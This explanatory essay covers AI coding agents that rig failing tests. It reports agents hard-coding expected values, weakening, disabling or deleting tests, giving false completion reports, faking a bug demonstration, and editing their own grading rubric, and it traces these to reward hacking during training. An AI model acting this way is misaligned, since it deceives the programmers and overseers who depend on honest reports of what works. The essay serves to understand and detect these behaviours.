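# How programmers reacted to coding assistants that rig failing tests

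## How a coding assistant can make tests pass without fixing the code

Test rigging means making a program's tests pass without making the program work. In 2025 many programmers complained that AI coding assistants did this. When asked to fix failing tests, an assistant would write the expected answers into the code, loosen or delete the tests, or leave a function empty, and then report success. These assistants were coding agents (AI tools that edit files and run commands themselves), such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor.

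Some programmers treated the rigging of tests as a quality defect to manage, some as a breach of trust, and some as a sign that the assistants' training had rewarded the wrong thing. Many held more than one of these views. The rigging works the same way whichever view one takes, and a few lines of code are enough to show how.

### Tests, assertions and the green run

A test is a small program that runs one part of a larger program on a known input and checks that the result is the expected one. The check is written as an assertion, a line of code stating a condition that must be true for the test to pass.

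Take a function `is_prime`, which should return True for a prime number and False for any other. Suppose a programmer has written it on the theory that a number is prime if it is 2 or odd:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n == 2 or n % 2 == 1
```

Three tests go with it, each holding one assertion:

```python
def test_two():
    assert is_prime(2) == True

def test_seven():
    assert is_prime(7) == True

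def test_nine():
    assert is_prime(9) == False
```

Nine is three times three, so the third assertion is right and the function is wrong. A programmer who runs the tests with pytest, a common tool for Python, gets a report in the format that pytest's *Get Started* guide shows, with a line for each failure and a count at the end:

```
FAILED test_primes.py::test_nine - assert True == False
1 failed, 2 passed
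```

Programmers call a run with a failure red and a run without one green.

Strictly, a passing run here would show only that the code gives the expected results for 2, 7 and 9. Programmers infer more because they treat the tests as a sample, and code that gets 9 right for the right reason will probably get 15 right too. That inference is sound only if nobody tailored the code to those three tests or changed the tests to match the code.

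While both hold, the inference is very useful. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on engineering practice at Google, Bender describes how fragile the server behind Google Search became around 2005. At one point, more than 80% of its releases contained bugs that affected users and had to be rolled back. The team's technical lead then required tests with every code change, and within a year emergency releases fell by half. This is a company's account of its own success, with no comparison team, but it explains the habits that grew up around tests. For example, Bender writes that a reviewer at Google need not walk through every case in the code and can instead check that each case has a passing test. He also warns that tests "derive their value from the trust engineers place in them."

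### One bug, several ways to a green run

The honest fix replaces the bad theory with a real check, trying every possible divisor:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

It is slow for large numbers, but it is right for all of them.

Special-casing, which many programmers call hard-coding, means writing code that returns the right answer only for the inputs the tests use:

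```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 9:
        return False
    return n == 2 or n % 2 == 1
```

The tests pass, but the function still reports 15, 21 and 25 as prime. A cruder version replaces all the arithmetic with `return n in (2, 7)`, which wrongly reports 3 and 5 as not prime.

A stub is a function that exists but does no real work:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return True
```

This stub fails because it returns a fixed value, while two of the tests expect True and the third expects False. Such a stub passes only when the tests are less thorough than these or when someone edits the tests too.

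Editing them takes very little. A weakened assertion still runs the function but accepts more than it should:

```python
def test_nine():
    assert is_prime(9) in (True, False)
```

With this change, any answer passes, even the stub's. A worse variant copies the program's wrong output into the test, as in `assert is_prime(9) == True`. The test then requires the bug, so it will fail when someone later fixes the code.

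The next edit keeps the test's name and discards its content:

```python
def test_nine():
    assert True
```

Here the test never calls `is_prime` at all. People write tests that cannot fail by accident too, usually in subtler forms; *Tautological assertions are not always caused by aliasing* (2025) is a programmer's account of several that he ran into. The last option is to delete the test. Programmers read changes as a diff, a listing in which a minus sign marks each line removed and a plus sign each line added, and in a diff the deletion looks like this:

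```diff
-def test_nine():
-    assert is_prime(9) == False
```

These practices predate AI. The common mistakes Beck lists in *Canon TDD*, his short definition of test-driven development (writing each test before the code that satisfies it), include deleting assertions "so the test pretends to pass" and pasting computed values into a test as the expected ones. Osherove admits to a milder case in *Unit Testing Denial Pattern #1*. After a long repair job, one test still failed, and he told the colleague working beside him that it was probably no longer valid and might need to be removed, though both of them knew it was valid.

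### What a reader of the changes would notice

| Edit | pytest's count | `is_prime(15)` (should be False) | File that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 3 passed | False | code |
| Special case for 9 | 3 passed | True | code |
| Stub alone | 1 failed, 2 passed | True | code |
| Weakened assertion | 3 passed | True | test |
| `assert True` | 3 passed | True | test |
| Deleted test | 2 passed | True | test |

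Someone who looks only at the test count will catch just the deletion, and only if they remember that there used to be three tests. Someone who reads the diff has a much better chance, since `assert True` and a block of removed lines are both easy to spot. A weakened assertion is harder to catch because the edit can be as small as one word, and programmers often change tests for good reasons, such as new requirements. The special case `if n == 9` stands out in a function this short, but a similar line in four hundred lines of tax rules could pass for one of the many real exceptions. A stub is obvious in a small diff but easy to miss among thirty new functions.

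All this assumes that somebody opens the test file. Reviewers tend to neglect test files even when people wrote the code. Bacchelli (2022), summarizing a 2018 study he co-wrote, reported that when a change touched both tests and production code (the code that users run), reviewers were about half as likely to discuss the test files as the production files. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) replicated the study and found that reviewers spread their attention more evenly on the code-hosting site GitHub than on Gerrit, the review tool in the original work. Reviewers on both still went to the production code first, and their comments about tests on GitHub dealt more with surface tidying and less with finding defects.

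Agents increase the amount of code to review. In the developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56% said they inspected the diff when reviewing an agent's code, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites repository studies in which many agent-written pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a project) received no human review. Even when nobody has altered the tests, passing them can be weak evidence that the code works. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that in 64.8% of agents' Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

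### Why agents made an old shortcut matter

Unlike Osherove, who had a colleague beside him, a coding agent often works with nobody watching. Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025, the same day as its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Willison, 2025, blog post *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). In its announcement, Anthropic said the tool could edit files and write and run tests, and that in early trials it had finished in one pass work that would take a person 45 minutes or more. OpenAI followed in May with Codex. According to *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025), the agent worked on a task for between 1 and 30 minutes in its own isolated copy of the project, and OpenAI had trained the underlying model so that it could "iteratively run tests until it receives a passing result."

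When such an agent is given the `is_prime` project and asked to fix the failing test, it runs pytest, reads "1 failed, 2 passed", edits a file and runs pytest again. It repeats this until pytest reports no failures. Any edit in the table that achieves this ends the loop, whether or not it fixes the code.

The makers of coding assistants recommend giving the agent tests to run. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for Claude Code explains that without a check to run, the agent stops when the work "looks done", and the user has to find every mistake. A test suite makes the difference between "a session you watch and one you walk away from." Users can also install a script that keeps the agent from finishing while the tests fail, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. By default the tool asks permission before it changes a file, but Anthropic admits that after the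 tenth approval people are only clicking through. OpenAI wrote that Codex reports test failures openly and that users must still review everything it produces. To guard against fixes that change the tests, Anthropic's training material *Give Claude a feedback loop* now advises users to block edits to the test files while the agent works on a fix, or to reject any fix that touches a test.

Training can have the same weak point. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and an automatic process adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. For coding tasks, the score often comes from tests. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes the usual method: take a real pull request that fixed a bug, restore the project to its state before the fix, let the model work on it, and reward the model if the tests then pass. Suppose `is_prime` were such a task, worth 1 point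 for passing all three tests and 0 otherwise. An honest fix scores 1, but so does the special case `if n == 9`, while a serious attempt at a general solution that gets one case wrong scores 0. On a hard task where nearly all general attempts fail, the special case may be the only approach that ever scores, and training then makes the model more likely to use it again. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A better grader can prevent some of it, since a special case for 9 earns nothing if the final tests use numbers the model has not seen and are in files it cannot edit. How much this explains the behavior of the 2025 assistants is still in dispute.

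### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic described two of these methods in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the document in which it reported its own tests of that model. Under the heading "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", it wrote that the model "occasionally resorts to special-casing in order to pass test cases" in environments like Claude Code. Most often the model did this by "directly returning expected test values rather than implementing general solutions", as in `return n in (2, 7)`. Anthropic also saw it "modifying the problematic tests themselves to match the code's output", as in `assert is_prime(9) == True`. The section doesn't mention stubs or deleted tests, and it gives no rate.

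The model would typically try several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging each time. Only after repeated failures would it sometimes write a special case for the tests that still failed. Anthropic said this was more likely when the model could not find a complete solution, when edge cases would not fit into a general one, or when the tests contradicted each other. If one test requires `is_prime(9)` to be True and another requires it to be False, no correct program can pass both, and the only honest outcome is to stop and tell the user.

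The model often labeled the workaround with a comment in the code, such as "# special case for test XYZ". Reviewers can search for such comments, but finding none is only weak evidence that the code has no special cases. Anthropic also describes in the card an experiment in which researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions containing a fragment of grading code that gave away an answer. The model's written reasoning acknowledged the fragment in 0% of the cases where it switched to that answer.

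Anthropic wrote that the behavior "emerged as a result of 'reward hacking' during reinforcement learning training." Trial users had not reported it, because it was rare in ordinary use and mostly appeared after many attempts. Automated classifiers found it in the training records, and Anthropic put what it called partial mitigations in place before launch. It said these had made the behavior much less frequent in typical use, and it released the model knowing that some of the behavior remained. Three months later, Anthropic used stronger wording in its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models, writing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "showed a tendency" towards hard-coding and special-casing. Taucher (2025) quoted the passage, which is about reward hacking, in an online forum for users of the proof language Lean.

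For users who still encountered the problem, the February card recommended adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, telling it to "focus on creating robust, general solutions" and not to write special cases for tests. It also recommended monitoring the agent for signs of trouble: many rounds of editing and testing on a single file, comments that suggest special handling for a test, and unexpected changes to the test files.

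## What programmers complained about in 2025

In June 2025, a Reddit user posted a complaint titled "Claude just casually deleted my test file to 'stay focused'" in a forum for Claude users. *ImpossibleBench*, a research paper on test rigging, cites the post on its first page. According to the paper, the assistant deleted the file when unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) failed, "instead of fixing the underlying bug."

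The post's title gives "stay focused" as the reason for the deletion and doesn't mention a failing test or a bug. That sounds more like an agent removing something it considered a distraction. Deleting a test because it fails is test rigging, whereas deleting one because it seems irrelevant is careless but doesn't make a failing run pass. The title fits either explanation, so it is better evidence that Claude deleted a programmer's test file than that it did so to get rid of a failure.

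### Reports of rigged tests

Complaints about Claude Code began soon after its release in February. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay that was on the discussion forum LessWrong by April 2025, mentions "many users of Claude Code on X" who reported that it regularly engaged in reward hacking. The essay gives no count, and it collects examples to persuade safety researchers to work on the problem, which would have meant looking for such posts. Still, the reports fit what Anthropic had disclosed about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Claude Code was using at the time. Another programmer on LessWrong described Claude Code repeatedly hard-coding the outputs for n = 1, 2 and 3, which was enough to pass the tests. In several attempts at the same function, it never produced a general solution.

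Complaints continued with the next model, Claude Sonnet 4. One LessWrong user wrote that when it had permission to edit a failing test, its default was to make the test pass unconditionally and then tell a long story about the logic error it had found and fixed. That would combine the `assert True` edit with a false completion report. The user was describing an impression and gave no count. Other readers were unsure what such complaints meant. One thought a similar remark referred to code written to fit the numbers in the test, and considered a loosened test less likely because file permissions could easily prevent it.

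A blog post of 10 September 2025 on the software site microservices.io, *Claude Code* (2025), is more specific. Its author had seen the agent disable failing tests, remove the parts that failed, or delete the tests entirely, and quoted several of what the post calls its excuses:

- After the unit tests passed, Claude Code described the failing integration tests (tests of several parts working together) as "not critical for the core functionality" and went on to commit the work, that is, to save it in the project's history.
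- It proposed to disable the integration tests "temporarily" so that it could commit.
- Some tests failed while reading messages from Kafka, a system that passes data between programs. Claude Code decided to "simplify" them so that they checked only whether data had reached the database.

The Kafka edit would be the hardest to notice afterwards, because the tests would still run and check something real, but not the part that had been failing. Claude Code announced each of these steps in its running commentary, so a programmer who read along would have known, though one who came back later to a finished commit might not. The author concluded that Claude Code "can't be trusted to leave the codebase in a passing state", and the post's full title warns against a setting that lets the agent commit without asking.

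Some accounts came from people who were otherwise enthusiastic about the tools. *Agentic coding and agentic software testing go together*, an undated letter from the AI education company deeplearning.ai, reports that teams there used coding agents a lot and had seen one modify test code to make the tests easier to pass. It also lists bugs that took people weeks to find and a password reset that an agent had made less secure to simplify development. The letter doesn't name the agents. The writer's solution was more testing, with AI writing the tests. The writer had never adopted test-driven development because writing tests was so much work, and AI had removed much of that work.

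Dan Luu's essay *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, published in 2026, describes a case in which OpenAI's Codex rigged a test to fail rather than pass. Codex suggested that a particular commit had introduced a bug, and said it had written a test confirming this. Luu asked for a video, and Codex produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the commit and failed after it. Luu was suspicious, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

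In *Agent/Model issues understanding the proper...precedence with unit test fixes*, a thread on Cursor's user forum probably from August 2025, a programmer made the opposite complaint about which file the agent changed. The programmer had told the agent to run a project's unit tests. One group failed, the tests for a guard, which is code that checks whether a request comes from a logged-in user. The programmer had reviewed both the guard and the test cases, and they were fine. The fault was in the mocks, stand-in objects that imitate other parts of the program during a test. The agent "fixed" the failure by changing the guard to suit the mocks, and when the programmer looked into it, the agent readily gave the mocks' design as its reason. The programmer had often run into this problem and wanted agents to try repairing the mocks first.

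The agent didn't weaken any test in that case, so it isn't test rigging as defined here, but the tests passed even though the program got worse. The case also complicates Anthropic's advice to block edits to test files while an agent works on a fix, because mocks are usually in those files. With them locked, an agent could only have stopped to ask or changed the guard, which is the change this programmer objected to.

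### How the programmers found out

The programmers who explained how they noticed the problem had been watching the agent or checking its work by hand, and none of them learned of it from the test results. The microservices.io blogger read the agent's commentary, the Cursor user was reviewing changes, and Luu repeated the experiment himself. Massively Parallel Procrastination's *That time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) describes how, the previous autumn, the blogger stopped Claude just before it ran a command to delete everything with "test" in its name.

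Complaints are limited evidence because programmers complain only about what they catch. If an assistant adds a special case to make a test pass and nobody notices, nobody posts about it. If that code causes a failure months later, the programmer may take it for an ordinary bug.

Complaints also can't be turned into a rate, because they come without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had such a count when it examined OpenAI's model o3 before release. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* quotes METR's finding that o3 tried to reward hack in between 1% and 2% of all attempts at two sets of tasks. That figure is for METR's test tasks and may not hold for ordinary programming.

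### Why so many of the complaints are about Claude

Most of the accounts that name a tool or model name Claude. Popularity alone could produce that pattern. Suppose one agent runs a million sessions and another runs 100,000, both rig a test in one session out of 1,000, and one affected user in 100 posts about it. The first agent will be the subject of ten posts and the second of one, although they are equally reliable. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

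Where programmers posted adds to the effect. The Reddit post appeared in a forum devoted to Claude, where complaints about Codex would be out of place. Complaints on Cursor's forum are harder to attribute to a particular model, because Cursor lets users choose among models from several companies. Programmers there may blame Cursor for what a Claude model did, or name both, as in the thread *Claude and Cursor taking too many liberties*. The programmer with the faulty mocks mentioned only "the agent/model".

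Claude's rigging may also have been easier to see. In one part of *ImpossibleBench*, researchers added contradictory tests to real programming tasks, so that no honest program could pass. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of them anyway, close to GPT-5's 54% and o3's 49%. Among the passes that the researchers classified, the Claude models had edited the tests more than 79% of the time, while GPT-5 and o3 had used several methods, including special-casing. An edited test is generally easier to spot in a diff than a special case, so if the models behaved the same way in ordinary use, Claude's users would have caught more of the rigging and complained more, even if Claude rigged tests no more often than the other models. The experiment did not examine complaints, so this is only a possible explanation.

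Popularity and visibility don't make the individual reports less credible. The microservices.io post, which quotes the agent, is good evidence that Claude Code weakened and disabled tests for at least one programmer. But it can't be used to rank tools or estimate what most programmers thought, because people who never had the problem, or who restored the file without much concern, had little reason to write about it.

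### Lies, interns and genies

Programmers often described the behavior in words that implied a cause, though not always one they would have defended. "Lie", the clearest example, implies that the agent knew the truth and concealed it. Luu used the word for Codex's statement that it lacked permission to record the real environment. But in the Cursor thread *Cursor Agent Lies*, from about August 2025, the user who had lost several days' work doubted that the agent had "ill intentions" and guessed that saving had been broken. A commenter on the LessWrong essay thought that current models probably weren't being deliberately dishonest, since they would likely admit to reward hacking if pressed.

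The microservices.io blogger uses a milder word, "excuses", since an excuse can be sincere and still be a bad reason. In the same post, the blogger suggests "Garbage In, Garbage Out", an old programmers' saying that bad input produces bad output. On that explanation, the fault lies in whatever went into the model, and the model's honesty isn't at issue.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, some people compared Claude to an intern, which implies that it is inexperienced and that a senior colleague should review its code before it goes out. One commenter thought the comparison was too kind. This person said Claude was like a new intern every 15 to 30 minutes, roughly the time it took to fill the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time). After that, it might delete the fix it had just spent that time making. The commenter added that no intern could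 be that malicious, so the complaint blamed both forgetfulness and malice.

In *Genie Wants to Leap*, Beck calls the tools genies. A genie in a story grants the wish as spoken, so the word draws attention to the gap between what programmers ask for and what they want. An assistant told to "make the tests pass" can do so by rigging the tests instead of fixing the code.

The term "reward hacking" came from researchers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (5 June 2025) applied it to models that modified tests or scoring code, or obtained the answers used to check their work. By then, ordinary users were already encountering the term through Anthropic's documents. The passage that Taucher shared with Lean users on 26 May lists hard-coding and special-casing as separate examples, though programmers often treat them as the same thing. It uses "special-casing" for any solution that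 isn't general enough.

The LessWrong essay defines reward hacking without mentioning training, so a programmer can use the term for any rigged test without knowing how the company trained the model. The deeplearning.ai letter seems to use it this way, as a label for what the agent did. But a reader who takes "reward" literally will conclude that the model picked up the habit in training, because nobody gives an agent rewards while it fixes a customer's tests. That may be right, but a programmer who sees only the changed test can't check.

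The term "reward hacking" came from research on training and later appeared in ordinary bug reports. In the 2026 thread *Cursor Agent (Composer/Auto) "Reward Hacked" its own QA rubric to pass evaluation*, a user described a setup in which one agent wrote code and others judged it against a rubric, a file of criteria. The coding agent added fake criteria that its code could easily meet to its own copy of the rubric, and the judging agents used that copy. The user treated this as a fault in the product and asked for a list of protected files that agents cannot change.

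### The replies

People who complained often heard that they were using the tool badly. When users in the *Too many liberties* thread objected that the agent was deleting things it shouldn't, including critical functionality, a reply recommended keeping chats short and on a single topic, and including less context that was only loosely relevant. "I am so tired of this advice/suggestion," one user answered. Another participant had found a similar approach useful and had written a set of rules that made moving to a new chat less painful. That thread is about deleted features and doesn't mention tests, but the same argument continued in 2026. In *Delusions of testing*, a Cursor thread from early that year about an agent that didn't ask its user to try out a change, one reply began by objecting that the user hadn't provided the prompt or named the model.

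The objection is reasonable, because nobody else can repeat the session without those two facts. Wording can also make a large difference. On one set of impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 and o3 both rigged the tests more than 85% of the time under loose instructions. Under strict instructions, which told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. Even the loose instructions told the models in capital letters not to modify the tests. So a user who wrote a poor prompt can still have a fair complaint about what the agent did.

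Another 2026 reply on Cursor's forum blamed the model. In *Agent audit regression*, a user had reported that Composer 2.5 Fast, running inside Cursor, gave code a PASS although further tests found serious problems. The reply called this "model behavior" rather than a bug in the product, because Cursor had no mechanism behind the verdict and PASS was just text the model had generated. It said written rules could steer the model, but the model could still fail to follow them, especially in long sessions. The reply also gave an innocent explanation for why the agent had skipped some of the tests. The command the agent used to list the project's files leaves out any that the user has not yet added to version control, the system that records changes to a project.

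Some programmers had never seen the problem. One on Hacker News had often heard that agents would do anything to make a failing test pass, but had not experienced it. He or she had found Claude decent at debugging tests since version 4.0 and much better since 4.5. Another, replying to a worry that agents would cheat by looking at tests they weren't supposed to see, had read through the agents' logs and found no case of it. Like the complaints, these reports are limited because each covers one person's projects. They also depend on the version used, since someone who began with Claude 4.5 in the autumn was describing a different model from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet that others had trouble with in the spring.

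## The view that it is a quality defect to be managed

Some programmers who caught an assistant rigging tests cleaned up and kept using it. They saw the rigging as a known fault in a useful tool and thought the sensible response was a routine that would catch it. The programmer behind the blog alexop.dev quotes a complaint about agents that take shortcuts and remove failing tests, and replies that "this is a workflow problem, not a model problem." In the workflow proposed there, a person settles the specification, agents do the work unattended, and a person reviews the pull request.

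Andrew Marble came to a similar verdict in March 2025, judging the tool a net gain despite a more frustrating experience. He wanted a checker for untrusted variables, meaning variables whose contents come from outside the program, such as text typed into a web form. The assistant hard-coded a name, which is the same trick as `return n in (2, 7)` because the checker could handle the example in front of it and little else. When Marble objected, the assistant did not do what he asked.

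A hypothetical example helps explain that verdict. If an assistant saves an hour on each of nine tasks, then rigs a test on the tenth and wastes two hours, its user is still seven hours ahead. But this calculation leaves out any rigging the user missed, and Marble could count only what he had noticed.

### One line in an instruction file

Jesse Vincent, who writes the blog Massively Parallel Procrastination, had more success than Marble in stopping the behavior. In fall 2025 he noticed Claude remove one assertion from a test. A day later it deleted a whole file of tests in a project he was still working on. On the third day it tried to delete all his tests, but he stopped it.

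Vincent then opened five Claude Code sessions and gave each the same prompt, which said that Claude had been deleting tests and that it was getting worse, and asked why. In four of them, Claude gave nearly the same answer. It pointed to his CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. The file made Claude responsible for all tests and treated even one failing test as close to failure of the whole project. Claude suggested that this was making it anxious, and that tests that don't exist can't fail. Vincent had lost the logs by the time he wrote this up, so the wording is his paraphrase.

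The explanation is a plausible guess rather than evidence of the cause, because it came from new sessions, none of which had deleted anything. They generated it from the instruction file and a prompt describing what had happened. The similarity of the four answers adds little, since all four sessions ran on the same tool and used the same file. Anthropic's experiment with leaked answers is another reason for caution, because it showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer.

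Vincent's next step is better evidence. He added one line to the file: "The only thing worse than a failing test is a reduction in test coverage". There had been three incidents in three days, and when he told the story months later, on 30 April 2026, there had been no more. The change is striking, but he didn't run the old file alongside the new one, and Anthropic released newer models in the meantime.

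Vincent told Claude which of two bad outcomes was worse because, in his experience, models were bad at following rules that begin with "Don't" or "Never". He also thought blocking edits to test files would be "counterproductive at best", though Anthropic later advised the opposite.

Other programmers wrote the bans anyway. One instruction file, *my ~/.claude/claude.md*, has a line, partly in capitals, telling the agent never to ignore a failing test or change a test to make its code pass. piazzatron (2026), in *Claude.md 1*, instead tells the agent to stop at once when it gets stuck, report the problem and wait, with no "hacky workaround". That is close to the strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench*, which worked far better on GPT-5 than on o3. The files show only that their owners felt a need for such rules.

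Vincent's line depends on what "coverage" means. Programmers usually measure it as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. MacIver (2026) and his colleagues set the minimum at 100%. In the `is_prime` example, someone could delete `test_nine` and coverage would stay at 100%, because the tests for 2 and 7 still run the function's only line. Removing one assertion, the first thing Vincent caught, might not lower coverage either.

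MacIver relies on more than the number. He had Claude write some Rust macros (code that generates other code) that he probably couldn't have written himself and doesn't fully understand. He decided what the macros should do, worked out how they could go wrong, and made sure each possible failure had a test. He and his colleagues review the tests "if anything more thoroughly" than the code, which reverses the habit Bacchelli found among reviewers. This is a coherent way to manage the defect, because someone who can't judge the code can still judge whether a test expects the right result, such as `is_prime(9)` being False.

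### Beck and the genie

Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming (a way of working in small, tested steps) and is one of the main advocates of test-driven development, has described his routine with coding agents in many posts and interviews. On the Feedforward Member Podcast he summed up his comparison of agents to a genie: "You get what you asked for, not what you wanted." He is also enthusiastic about them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *TDD, AI agents and coding with Kent Beck* (2025) reports that he had been programming for 52 years and had grown tired of learning yet another language or framework, but that agents had made him ambitious again. It calls test-driven development a "superpower" for working with agents and says Beck was having trouble stopping them from deleting tests.

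One of Beck's projects was a B+ tree, a structure that databases use to keep records in order. According to Aktagon's *Augmented Coding*, a summary of his post about the project, his first two attempts became so complicated that the AI stalled. On the third, he watched the intermediate results and gave the AI narrow instructions, such as adding the keys in reverse order for the next test. The library took four weeks and was competitive with the standard ones, slower at some operations and faster at others.

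Beck watched for three signs that the AI was going off track: "loops", building things he hadn't asked for, and disabling or deleting tests. When a reader asked what "loops" meant, Beck replied that he meant the AI repeating itself endlessly, and that he hadn't seen it do so for a couple of weeks.

A programmer who treats a deleted test as a warning sign does more than restore it, because the deletion suggests that the task has become too hard for the agent. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which special-cased tests mostly after repeated failures. Beck argues that in a large redesign, small changes pile up until the agent can't move forward, and then it deletes tests or fakes the implementation. He recommends keeping the old version working alongside the new one and running the tests at every step, so that the agent never has to make one large change.

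For ordinary work, Beck wrote test-first instructions, which *Kent Beck's TDD System Prompt* (spilist, 2025) reproduces from his post. When Beck types "go", the agent writes the next test from a file of planned tests, then writes only enough code to make it pass. It then tidies the code if needed, running the tests after each step. It may commit only when every test passes and no compiler warnings remain, and it must commit tidying separately from new behavior.

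Taken literally, "only enough code" permits special-casing. If the first planned test is for 7, `return True` is enough. The test for 9 rules that out, but adding `if n == 9` would satisfy it. Tests for 15, 21 and 25 follow, until writing a general solution is easier than adding another exception. The protection against special-casing therefore comes from whoever chooses the next test.

The copied instructions contain no rule against deleting tests, and an agent that deletes a failing test has met the condition for committing. Beck did have such a rule, and in *Persistent Prompting* (2025) he listed it among the things he was getting tired of telling the agent over and over.

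Other programmers use shorter instructions. Willison (2026) recommends the phrase "Use red/green TDD", which asks the agent to write the tests, confirm that they fail and then work on the code until they pass. A speaker on the Agile Mentors Podcast explained that if you have seen the test fail, you know it now passes because of something you did. Confirming the failure would also expose a test such as `assert True`, which never fails. It does not protect against an agent that writes a sound test, sees it fail and later weakens it.

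Agents also follow the routine inconsistently. Please Engage's *Dual-loop BDD is the new Red-green TDD* (2026) quotes the programmer Justin Searls, who found the red/green instruction "woefully insufficient" because agents wrote many unit tests to raise coverage without making sure the product worked. The blogger who quoted him had not had bad results, but did see Claude Code write most or all of the tests up front. One of Beck's readers, whose AI had often ignored instructions to work test-first, built an editor extension that records the current phase in a file. The agent reads the file before doing anything, and only the programmer can change the phase.

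### One agent for the tests, another for the code

A stricter arrangement gives the two jobs to different agents. The first reads the specification, writes the tests and confirms that they fail. It has no code of its own that needs to pass them. The second writes code to make the tests pass but has no permission to edit the test files, so it cannot weaken or delete a test. A coordinator, usually the programmer's main session, compares the results with the specification.

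In *Genie Fight*, Beck proposes the same separation for measuring speed. One genie makes the program faster and another times it, in environments that cannot communicate. He attributes misleading benchmark results to "the incentive structure" rather than the model, so although he is a leading practitioner of the defect reading, he is close to the optimization reading on this point.

In a Hacker News thread about leaving agents to work overnight, one commenter treated the tests as a second, crude version of the program. If the code and the tests are each wrong 5% of the time, the commenter calculated, both are wrong together in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05), which explains the appeal of a second check.

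That holds only if the two kinds of error are independent. Suppose that when an ambiguous specification makes the code wrong, the agent writing the tests misreads the specification the same way half the time. The combined rate is then 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, ten times as high. Two agents running on the same model could easily share a misreading. The calculation also assumes that the tests cover everything. Another commenter pointed out that a test expecting 4 from the inputs 2 and 2 would pass with either multiplication or exponentiation.

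The thread has cases on both sides. One programmer built a suite of more than 300 tests for an email protocol with Claude's help, then asked Claude for a mail server. About 100 of the tests failed at first. Claude worked for 45 minutes without further prompting, and the whole suite passed. A suite that large makes special-casing laborious, though the programmer didn't mention checking for it. Someone else described a colleague's attempt to translate an existing project into Rust with AI. The result compiled and passed its own tests but was "just wrong at a fundamental level".

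Separate agents don't prevent special-casing either if the agent writing the code can read the tests. In the same Hacker News discussion, a programmer told a coordinator to watch for suspiciously easy passes and look for ambiguity in the specification, but called this "not a complete defense".

### Careless people do it too

The view that test-rigging is a quality defect is plausible largely because human programmers also doctor or dismiss failing tests, as Beck and Osherove describe. If people do this under pressure, the problem is old, and software teams already have reviews and version control to deal with it.

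Pressure from above may lead both people and coding assistants to hide failures. Beck (2025) wrote in October that a manager who demands "No Bugs!" without changing anything else should expect "no *reported* bugs". Vincent's instruction file similarly treated one failing test as a disaster. If the comparison holds, the person giving the orders shares the blame and can fix part of the problem by giving better ones.

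A university teacher in the Hacker News thread gave a milder example. The teacher gave students starter code, a specification and a set of tests, and warned them that the private tests used for grading would be similar but not identical. For months, students came to office hours saying "but my code passes the tests". They hadn't rigged anything, but they took passing the tests as proof that their code was correct. The same mistake lets an agent's rigged test go unnoticed.

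The comparison with human colleagues is weaker for memory and volume. A colleague who is told once not to delete tests will usually remember, but Beck had to keep telling his assistant, and Vincent had to put the lesson in a file that every new session would read. Another commenter in that thread joked that there is a limit to how much garbage a programmer can type in the time available, whereas an AI will supply 25,000 lines. Review practices that suit human programmers may therefore fail with AI. Anecdotes can't show how often people or agents actually rig tests, which would have to be measured.

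Experience with human programmers also raises some concern about cost. One of Beck's readers was reminded of offshore programmers he worked with in the early 2000s, who delivered exactly what the contract asked for. His company and others concluded that offshoring saved less money than its promoters had claimed.

### What the watching costs

Marble's experience counts against the claim that ordinary practice keeps the fault in check. He recognized the hard-coding and asked for something else, but the assistant ignored his request. Beck had similar trouble. In *Genies Getting Stuck*, Beck (2025) called it "hard-to-impossible" to get a genie to change its frame. Elsewhere Beck described the genie as "astonishingly bad at safe sequencing" and prone to abandoning a safe order of steps at the first resistance. A reader replied that Claude Code, which keeps a task list, had followed a sequence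 fairly well for him.

The usual answer is to stop arguing with the agent and return to an earlier version of the code. In o11ycast's *Ep. #80, Augmented Coding with Kent Beck*, Beck and the hosts recommended making many small commits, so that a programmer can discard bad work and start again from the last good state. Because the agent writes code quickly, discarding it wastes little time. This would have let Marble abandon the hard-coded version, though the next attempt might not have been better.

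It also requires somebody to notice that the stretch was bad. Jessica Kerr, one of the hosts, said she lets an agent change only as much code at once as she is willing to look at. The user's reading speed then matters more than the agent's speed. One of Beck's readers considered babysitting "absolutely necessary" to stop the agent from cheating or destroying working code. He had little success with anything complex but finished small tasks two to three times as fast as by hand, which was sometimes enough to justify a feature he would otherwise have skipped. This is one person's estimate, but it already includes the time spent supervising, and the view that cheating is a defect to be managed depends on a gain that remains after supervision.

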